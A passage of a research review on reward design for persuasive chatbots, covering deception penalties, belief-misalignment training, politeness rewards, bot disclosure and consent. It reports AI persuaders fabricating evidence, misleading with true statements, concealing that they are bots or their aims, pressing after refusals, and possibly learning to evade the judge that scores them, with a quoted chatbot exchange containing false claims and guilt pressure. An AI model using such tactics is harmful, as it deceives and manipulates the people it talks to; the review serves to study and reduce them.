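### Why coercion fell more than distortion

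Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, such as telling the juror what to believe. Distortive tactics, including fabrication and misrepresentation, were harder to remove. Wei and colleagues do not explain the difference, but several reasons are plausible.

Coercion is often a matter of phrasing. A persuader can stop instructing the juror to put guilt above 90% and keep the rest of the argument. But if an argument relies mainly on an invented confession, removing the confession weakens it more.

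A persuader also has many more chances to make a false claim than to make a threat. If each conversation contains 20 factual claims, and each claim has a 5% chance of being unsupported, about 64% of conversations will contain at least one unsupported claim. Even if training reduces the chance to 1% per claim, about 18% of conversations will still contain one.

Finally, the penalty is the same for one fabrication as for six, so cutting six to one doesn't raise the reward. GRPO makes this worse, because it rewards a conversation only for doing better than others in its group. If every conversation in the group contains a fabrication, all of them lose 0.3 and the penalty cancels out. A smaller penalty for each false claim would reward partial improvement, but the judge would have to count them reliably.

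### Why spotting fabrications did not stop them

Earlier tests had suggested that the persuaders often failed to recognise their own fabrications. Wei and colleagues therefore trained the models to recognise them while also training them to persuade. Between rounds, the model had to say whether a statement about the case was true. The training examples came in four kinds, with 481 of each:

- fabrications that the untrained persuaders had produced
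- real evidence
- real evidence with one detail changed
- real evidence in different words

The last two kinds prevented the model from relying on a statement's length or style. Because half the statements were true, it also couldn't succeed by calling everything false.

The models became almost perfect at this test, but they used about as many forbidden tactics as models without the extra training. The penalty greatly reduced forbidden tactics but did not significantly improve the models' ability to recognise fabrications.

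The model could recognise fabrications but still used them, probably because training rewarded accuracy and persuasion separately. One part of the training made it more likely to answer "false" when asked about an invented witness, while the other still made it more likely to invent one when this convinced the juror. Nothing lowered the reward for an argument that contained claims the model would have rejected. Recognising fabrications also does little to prevent other tactics, such as misstating the burden of proof.

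A developer could have the model check each draft and remove any claim it rejects before the listener sees it. Claims that fail the check then couldn't increase the persuader's reward. The developer would have to keep the checking model out of the persuasion training, because otherwise the reward could favour a checker that lets persuasive fabrications through.

### Penalising false beliefs

Another approach is to measure what the listener ends up believing instead of judging the persuader's words. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, call their measure belief misalignment. It is

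(‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖) / n

where φ is the list of true facts, b_0 and b_n are the listener's beliefs before and after the persuader's n messages, and ‖ ‖ adds up the differences. A positive score means that the listener has moved away from the truth.

Their main task is the house viewing, in which a seller knows five facts about the house. In this example, the buyer's beliefs are made up:

| Feature | Truth | Buyer's belief before | Buyer's belief after |
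|---|---|---|---|
| Large house | No | No | No |
| Garage | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quiet neighbourhood | No | No | Yes |
| Basement | Yes | No | Yes |
| Backyard | No | No | No |
| **Wrong beliefs** | | **2** | **1** |

If the seller sent three messages, the score is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. This counts as good behaviour, because the buyer learned two truths and only one falsehood. But a buyer who cares mainly about quiet has been badly misled. Weighting each fact by its importance to the buyer would reduce this problem.

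In a test with 60 conversations and 20 human raters, belief misalignment correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of deception. Four other measures correlated at 0.58 to 0.74, including a count of false statements at 0.61.

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the seller. The table shows some of their results, with misalignment scaled to run from 0 to 1.

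| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B Instruct (tuned to follow instructions) | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 70B Instruct, told to be honest | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 27B, told to be honest | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 8B, trained on filtered examples | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 8B, rewarded for the task and low misalignment (KTO) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
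| Llama 8B, rewarded for low misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The paper's main result is that the PPO version scored 77.6% lower on deception than the Instruct model (0.11 versus 0.49). It scored 74% lower than the model it started from. The paper does not explain how it scales the scores, and the original measure can be negative, so neither percentage has a simple meaning. The ranking of the sellers is more informative.

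Abdulhai and colleagues write that task performance did not suffer significantly, but the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Judging by its label, the best version seems to have been rewarded only for low misalignment. If so, the result shows that a model can learn to inform a buyer accurately when it isn't rewarded for doing otherwise. The version rewarded for both task performance and low misalignment was trained with a different method, KTO, and its misalignment was considerably higher.

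Training on filtered examples may have been the best compromise, since it lowered misalignment to 0.25 without reducing the task reward. Unlike the courtroom experiment, this training did not combine the examples with an outcome reward. Telling models to be honest had inconsistent effects. Gemma's misalignment was 0.33 with the instruction and 0.48 without it, while the larger Llama's was 0.75 with it and 0.67 without it.

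### Misleading with the truth

Checking individual statements cannot detect what Costello and colleagues call paltering, which is choosing true statements that create a false impression. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o could still promote theories this way. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where it was instructed to be accurate, arguing for a theory raised belief in it by 8.2 points.

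The penalty in the courtroom experiment leaves room for the same behaviour. Under the judge's instructions, an aggressive inference from real evidence doesn't count as misrepresentation, and the prosecutor may leave evidence out. In the stolen-clothes trial, a relative of one defendant, Mrs Ackerman, testified that she had carried the bag into the front room and didn't know how it reached the back room. The penalty-trained persuader doesn't mention this in the two rounds that Wei and colleagues print. It also presents a defendant's remark about not wanting a fuss as a kind of admission. In a real trial the defence could respond to both, but someone talking to a sales or donation chatbot usually has no one to do this for them.

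Belief misalignment can detect some of these cases because it measures what the listener believes. In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' charity conversations, the donor believes that the charity has already helped 100 children, which is false in that version of the task. When the donor asks for success stories, the charity worker talks about the $50,000 the charity has raised and does not correct the mistake. A reward for low misalignment would have favoured correcting it, while a penalty for false statements would not.

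The measure requires a list of relevant facts with known answers, which is easier to write for a house than for a political question. If all the evidence is listed but the right conclusion is uncertain, a developer could have a second simulated juror read the whole list, then reward the persuader more the closer the first juror's final belief is to the second's. Hiding inconvenient evidence would not increase the persuader's reward, but the persuader would no longer be trained to win convictions.

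### Can training learn to evade the judge?

All the penalties depend on a judge, and it follows from the break-even condition that training favours the kinds of deception the judge tends to miss. Filtering had a similar effect on Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, which stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

The courtroom results are particularly hard to interpret because the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, decided the penalties and counted the forbidden tactics afterwards. If it tends to mistake a certain kind of fabrication for real evidence, that fabrication could convince the juror, avoid the penalty and be left out of the final count. Wei and colleagues found similar trade-offs when another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror. This makes it less likely that the persuaders had learned only to exploit one juror, but it doesn't test whether they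 had learned to evade the model judging their tactics.

The human check of the judge's labels is somewhat reassuring, because it included conversations from models trained with the penalty. But those models had trained for only 100 steps, while the results above come from models trained for 200 steps, which had more time to learn tactics the judge misses. To test for evasion directly, researchers could have people label conversations from the start and end of training without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge missed a larger share of forbidden tactics at the end, part of the apparent improvement would be evasion.

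## What do reward terms for politeness, empathy and consent change?

Reward terms for politeness and empathy mainly change a chatbot's tone. Two studies rewarded donation chatbots for sounding like considerate human fundraisers. Raters found the chatbots fairly persuasive and empathetic, but neither study measured how easy it was to say no. How easily people can refuse depends more on what they know about the chatbot, and on whether it stops when they say no, than on its tone.

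### Matching the human persuader's emotion

Samad, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Empathetic Persuasion*, started with the same language model as PersRFI and trained it on the same charity conversations. At each of the persuader's turns, the model wrote two candidate replies, which software scored as follows:

R = 0.55 · emotion + 0.25 · strategy + 0.1 · similarity + 0.1 · repetition

Similarity measures how closely the wording matches the human persuader's reply, allowing for synonyms. For the emotion score, a classifier estimates how likely the candidate is to express each of 23 emotions. The score is the probability of the emotion in the human's reply, minus twice the total probability of all the others. If the human's emotion has probability p, the others share the remaining 1 − p, so the score is

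p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

The score is 1 when a match is certain, 0 when the probability of a match is two thirds, and −2 when a mismatch is certain. The strategy score works the same way, with persuasion strategies instead of emotions.

This term rewards the chatbot for expressing the same emotion as the human, whether or not that emotion is kind. The 23 emotions include guilt, anger and fear. If the classifier labels the human's message as guilty, a candidate reply that sounds equally guilty gets the highest score. The labels are also often wrong, and the paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 58% in one place and 67% in another.

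### The five parts of PEPDS

Mishra, Samad and colleagues (2022), in *PEPDS*, added politeness. The name stands for Polite and Empathetic Persuasive Dialogue System, and its reward is

R = 0.3 · strategy + 0.3 · emotion + 0.2 · politeness + 0.1 · coherence + 0.1 · non-repetition

The politeness term uses three categories from linguistics. Positive politeness is friendly and makes the listener feel good. Negative politeness avoids imposing on the listener. Off-record politeness only hints at a request. As with emotion, the chatbot scores well if it uses the same category as the human persuader, so it earns reward for unimposing language only where the human used it.

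Several of the printed formulas do not do what the text describes.

| Term | What the text says it rewards | What the printed formula rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, emotion and politeness | The same label as the human's reply | Nothing, because every candidate gets the same score |
| Coherence | Wording similar to the human's reply | The same |
| Non-repetition | Little overlap with the chatbot's previous message | More overlap |

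For the first three terms, the formula takes the probability of the label for the human's reply and subtracts twice the sum of the candidate's probabilities over all labels. That sum is always 1, so the candidate doesn't affect these terms. Samad and colleagues' formula leaves the human's label out of the sum, which fixes the problem, and Mishra and colleagues probably meant to use the same one. Both teams' formulas also add the overlap with the previous message to the reward, although both teams say they penalise repetition. Their software may have subtracted the overlap instead, since people rated both chatbots as less repetitive than PersRFI.

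Even with the intended formulas, a candidate reply can earn at most 1 point, while the human persuader's reply earns 10. Both systems therefore mainly learn to imitate people, as PersRFI does. Neither reward depends on whether the listener donated.

PEPDS also has a step that uses no reward, in which a separate model rewrites any finished reply that a classifier labels unempathetic. This raised the share of replies classified as empathetic from 67% to 78%. Annotators labelled about 80% of the human persuaders' messages empathetic, so "empathetic" is a broad category here.

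### What the human ratings can show

Samad and colleagues asked 20 people to talk to their chatbot and rate it. For PEPDS, three employees of the research group rated 40 conversations. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

| System | Persuasive | Empathetic | Consistent | Agreed to donate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | – | 3.95 | 50% |
| PersRFI | 2.98 | – | 4.17 | 61% |
| Samad and colleagues | 3.91 | 3.51 | 4.59 | 68% |
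| PEPDS without rewriting | 3.39 | 3.91 | 4.48 | 64% |
| PEPDS | 3.77 | 4.21 | 4.56 | 67% |

The first two rows are identical in both papers, and PersRFI's figures match those from its original test on Mechanical Turk, so both rows seem to be copied from that test. In it, about 50 strangers per system decided privately how much of their own pay to give. Comparing those results with the verdicts of 20 new users or three colleagues is a weak test of whether the new rewards work better. The 68% is also puzzling, because 20 people with one conversation each could produce 65% or 70% but nothing in between.

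The comparison between the two versions of PEPDS is more useful because the same people rated both. Rewriting raised persuasiveness by 0.38 points and empathy by 0.30. It also raised agreement to donate by 3 percentage points, or about one conversation in 40.

There is little evidence about the politeness term itself. The chatbot's politeness category matched the human's in only 41% of replies, and random guessing would give 33% if the three categories were equally common. Raters also scored how consistent the chatbot's politeness was, but the paper reports an average of 4.03 on a scale of 1 to 3, so either the scale or the score is wrong. Mishra and colleagues varied the weights of the five terms, but judged the results only by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They didn't ask people to rate a version without the politeness term.

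### Does polite wording make it easier to refuse?

A polite request that begins "if you would like to" reminds people that they have a choice, and a listener who doesn't fear seeming rude may find it easier to decline. Mishra and colleagues argue that politeness can emphasise the listener's freedom to be persuaded or not. In one of their conversations, the chatbot's draft says "we could donate a portion" of the listener's payment. The rewritten version begins "if you decide you would like to donate", which leaves the decision more clearly to the listener.

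However, the researchers in both studies added these terms because they expected them to make the chatbot more persuasive. Mishra and colleagues write that sound arguments may fail without a polite and empathetic tone. Friendliness can also make refusing harder, because people may not want to disappoint someone who has been kind to them. If a developer tunes the tone to raise donations, the chatbot will learn to leave people room to refuse only when doing so brings in more money.

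A chatbot can also make false claims and apply pressure in a gentle tone. In the same PEPDS conversation, the listener asks whether the charity is legitimate. The chatbot says it is and adds, "I have been working with them for the past two years now." It also says the charity is based in Nairobi, though its international headquarters are in London. When the listener later says they are unsure about donating, the chatbot asks, "Do you really care about children?" The listener says yes and eventually gives 50 cents. This conversation received the highest possible ratings for persuasiveness and politeness.

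Neither study measured how free people were to refuse. Raters judged qualities such as persuasiveness, empathy and fluency, and the researchers counted how many people agreed to donate. A chatbot that nobody felt able to refuse would have scored 100% on the donation measure. The researchers could have asked people whether they felt free to say no, or counted how many requests followed each refusal. Samad and colleagues do warn that others could use similar methods to coerce or manipulate people.

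Whatever tone a chatbot uses, people can consent to its persuasion only if they know it is a bot and what it is trying to achieve. They also need to be able to refuse without being asked again, and to withdraw afterwards.

### Knowing that it is a bot

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, a study that predates PersRFI, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a simpler, scripted chatbot ask 790 people to donate to Save the Children. They randomly labelled it "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". They also varied whether it began with questions about the charity, the listener's life, both or neither. As in the original charity experiment, people entered their donations privately.

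The label barely affected whether people thought they had talked to a person. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36.1% thought they had, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". One reason may be that many of the messages came from human persuaders. One message mentioned the thought of raising "my kids in Syria".

45% of people donated. The odds of donating were about 55% higher among those who thought Jessie was human. But the researchers did not randomly assign this belief. A pleasant conversation might both make Jessie seem human and encourage people to give, so the belief may not have caused the extra donations.

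When the researchers analysed only people who believed the label they saw, the bot label was associated with fewer donations. This comparison has a similar weakness, because it compares the third of people shown "Jessie" who thought they were talking to a human with the two thirds of people shown "Jessie (bot)" who recognised it as a bot.

In the same group, people who thought they were talking to a human were about twice as likely to give a different amount than they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that they promised more to save face. If so, people who recognise that they are talking to a bot may make fewer hollow promises as well as fewer donations.

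Disclosure had a much larger effect on sales calls. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive calls from chatbots or human workers. The calls were about renewing loans, according to Tannenbaum. Chatbots that did not disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

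A sales reward therefore strongly favors hiding the bot's identity. If 20 customers in 100 would buy from an undisclosed bot, only about four would buy after early disclosure. A chatbot that could choose whether to disclose this would earn roughly five times as much reward by not doing so. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but by then the customer has already heard much of the pitch under a false impression.

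Newer experiments have found smaller effects:

- **Calls to truck drivers.** *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes an experiment in which a chatbot called 11,000 drivers on behalf of a freight platform. The study found that disclosure at the start reduced the chance of a response by about 11%. Adding filler words and interjections to the chatbot's speech improved the results even when it had disclosed its identity.
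- **Advice about a donation.** Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation decision with a chatbot or another person, or make it without advice. People rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups.
- **Sales on websites.** In Tannenbaum's trial, every chatbot introduced itself with the line "I'm an AI shopping assistant." Javo still increased sales. Because there was no undisclosed version, the trial can't show how many sales the introduction cost.

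These studies differ in too many ways to prove that attitudes to bots have changed. Luo and colleagues did find that customers with experience of AI reacted less strongly to disclosure, and many more people have such experience now. An unexpected phone call also differs from a chat window that a customer chooses to open.

A developer doesn't need a reward term to disclose that the chatbot is a bot. Software can display a fixed message before the conversation starts, so the model can't omit the disclosure to increase sales. Training could still weaken the message's effect, for example by favouring human-sounding hesitations or stories about children. A developer who wants people to remember that they are talking to a bot would also have to penalise those.

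### Knowing what it wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether disclosing a chatbot's aim helps. In July 2026, 1,500 people in the UK talked to a chatbot about one of 60 political issues. The chatbot used the facts-and-evidence instruction that worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and had orders not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group received no disclosure. Another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. The third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including its position, its method and the order to conceal its aim.

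| What people were told | Change in opinion (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| It is an AI | 13.1 |
| It is an AI, and these are its instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no practical difference. The researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Almost 98% of people remembered the label, so they had not overlooked it. It probably made so little difference because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

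Disclosing the instructions roughly halved the effect. People who saw them argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they weren't simply leaving sooner. But everyone had to complete at least two rounds, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused to talk to the chatbot at all.

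The disclosure revealed both that the campaign wanted people's support and that it had told its chatbot to hide this, and it is unclear which mattered. People may have reacted mainly to the concealment. If so, a charity that openly asks for donations might lose much less by explaining its chatbot's aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that the effect may weaken as people get used to such disclosures, and that a company could describe its aims dishonestly.

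A less detailed warning had little effect in an online bookshop. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it without telling them. Among others who were warned that the chatbot would promote some books and saw "Sponsored" labels on them, 55.5% chose one, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but did not promote them, 26.8% chose one, so the warning removed at most about a sixth of promotion's effect. The warning did not quote the chatbot's instructions or explain its tactics, and people may also have less reason to resist a book recommendation than a political argument.

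Training could also include disclosure by showing a simulated listener the persuader's instructions before the conversation, so that tactics that depend on an unsuspecting listener would earn less reward. This would work only if the simulated listener became as wary as people do, which a developer could check by comparing its reactions with the results of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

### What California and the EU require

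Current law mostly covers whether people are told a bot is an AI, rather than what the bot is trying to achieve. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain, it requires chatbot providers to let people know they are talking to an AI. Their results suggest disclosure does little to protect people who already know. It probably matters more on the phone, where a bot can more easily pass for a person.

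A separate EU regulation requires political advertisements to carry a label that says they are political and names their sponsors. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose this regulation, which does not cover chatbots, as a model for disclosing a chatbot's purpose.

California has three relevant laws:

- **The bot law of 2019.** Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* gives the text. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication, if the goal is to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this section. The section does not mention charitable donations, so a donation chatbot that poses as a human may fall outside it.
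- **The companion chatbot law, SB 243.** Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that people who suffer harm from a violation can sue.
- **The customer service law, AB 1609.** The governor signed it on September 28, 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if customers are likely to be misled. They must also let customers ask for a human agent, and try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment. Penalties are up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following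 year, so this one should apply from January 2027.

These disclosure rules don't require a chatbot to stop asking after a refusal, or to reveal that developers trained it to increase sales or donations. The EU's ban on persistent unwanted sales messages comes closer to requiring a chatbot to stop.

### Having a refusal respected

Jessie, a donation chatbot, followed a script that had no plan for refusals. After a listener agreed to give, it asked, "Any chance you would consider making a greater donation?" If the listener did not agree, it worked through a fixed list of appeals and closed the conversation when the list ran out. Listeners could leave after ten turns. One complained that the chatbot "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". Shi and colleagues suggest that it may have misunderstood what people said, but it was also designed to continue after a refusal.

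The training rewards for donation chatbots do little to correct this. Some make it worthwhile to keep pressing after a refusal, as described earlier. A penalty for repetition could help more, but the one in PEPDS compares each message only with the chatbot's previous one, word by word. The chatbot could ask for money, mention a fact about the charity, and then ask again in the same words without being penalized. PersRFI's penalty also covers earlier messages, but a reworded request could still avoid it.

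The rewards used in PersRFI, PEPDS, Samad et al., Zeng et al., He et al. and Wei et al. have no explicit term for consent. Wei et al. penalise threats and other coercion, but a polite second request does not count as coercion. Other rewards may include a consent term, especially in commercial systems whose developers do not publish their methods.

### A reward that accepts no for an answer

The simplest consent term would subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each request made after a clear refusal. Suppose the reward is the money paid, minus 10 cents for each such request. If a second request has a 5% chance of bringing in $1, it adds 5 cents to the reward on average but the penalty takes away 10, so the chatbot should learn to stop. If the chance is 20%, the request adds 20 cents on average, and the chatbot should learn to ask again. So the penalty would protect people who refuse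 firmly, but not people who give in easily, who need protection most.

To avoid this, the reward could also ignore any money that the chatbot obtains by asking again:

r = m · (1 − x) − c · k

Here m is the money paid, k is the number of requests made after a refusal, and c is the penalty for each such request (10 cents in the table). The variable x is 1 if the donation followed such a request and 0 otherwise.

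| What happens | Money only | Fixed penalty | No credit after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listener agrees at once and gives $1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| The listener refuses and the chatbot says goodbye | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The listener refuses, is asked again and gives $1 | $1.00 | $0.90 | −$0.10 |
| The listener refuses twice | $0 | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| The listener refuses, later asks a question and offers $1 unprompted | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |

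In the last column, asking again never increases the reward, even if the listener gives in easily. In the last row, people can change their minds for their own reasons, such as learning that the charity works in their country.

This reward would probably fail in other ways. The chatbot would have only one chance to ask, so training could favour applying all the pressure before the first request. For example, it might describe dying children for eight turns and then ask politely. Discouraging this would require a separate penalty for manipulative tactics.

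Training could also reward a chatbot for avoiding refusals instead of respecting them. If it never asks directly, the listener has nothing to refuse. It could hint that most people give a dollar, or say that it will put the listener down for a dollar unless they object. Linguists call such hints off-record politeness, so a politeness reward might even encourage them. To prevent this, the judge would have to count hints as requests and not treat silence as agreement.

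Letting the listener reopen the subject creates another loophole. The chatbot could say goodbye but add that it wishes it could tell the listener what happened to one little girl. If the listener asks, the chatbot can continue without penalty. Companion apps already use this kind of bait to keep people from leaving.

The judge must also recognise indirect refusals. In one PEPDS conversation, the listener says they prefer to keep their giving closer to home, and later that they still have to think about it. Many people would take both replies as polite ways of declining. A narrow definition of refusal would let the chatbot keep pressing people who are too polite to be blunt, while a broad one would stop it from correcting a simple misunderstanding. A reasonable compromise would be to let the chatbot answer an objection once, with information only, and leave any new offer to the listener.

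Simulated listeners tend to be agreeable, which makes these behaviors harder to train. If the listeners rarely refuse, the consent term will rarely affect the reward. Developers would need simulated listeners that decline as people do, including indirectly, and should then ask real people whether they felt free to refuse.

### Being able to withdraw

A developer can make the reward account for withdrawal by counting a sale or donation only after a period in which the person can cancel, instead of when the conversation ends. Tannenbaum's trial measured revenue in roughly this way, subtracting refunds and cancellations for up to 30 days after the trial ended. Javo's training favoured replies that came before a booking or a stated wish to buy, whether or not the customer later cancelled.

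A delayed reward would count a cancelled donation as no donation, whereas Zeng and colleagues' reward penalizes a change of mind. The chatbot would still earn more reward by discouraging cancellations, so it should have no part in the cancellation process.

But people may not use the opportunity. In the bookshop experiment, participants could keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead, and between 30% and 39% kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot, compared with 1.2 points among those who had used an ordinary search page. If about 35% of the chatbot group kept the book at first, roughly one in seven of those people then gave it up.

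The others may have been happy with a book they would not otherwise have picked, or may not have thought it worth changing their minds over a dollar. Either way, a reward based on these final choices would have favoured the persuasive chatbot's promotion of sponsored books. The right to withdraw had no greater effect on people who had received the warning and seen the "Sponsored" labels, whose share also fell by 5 points.
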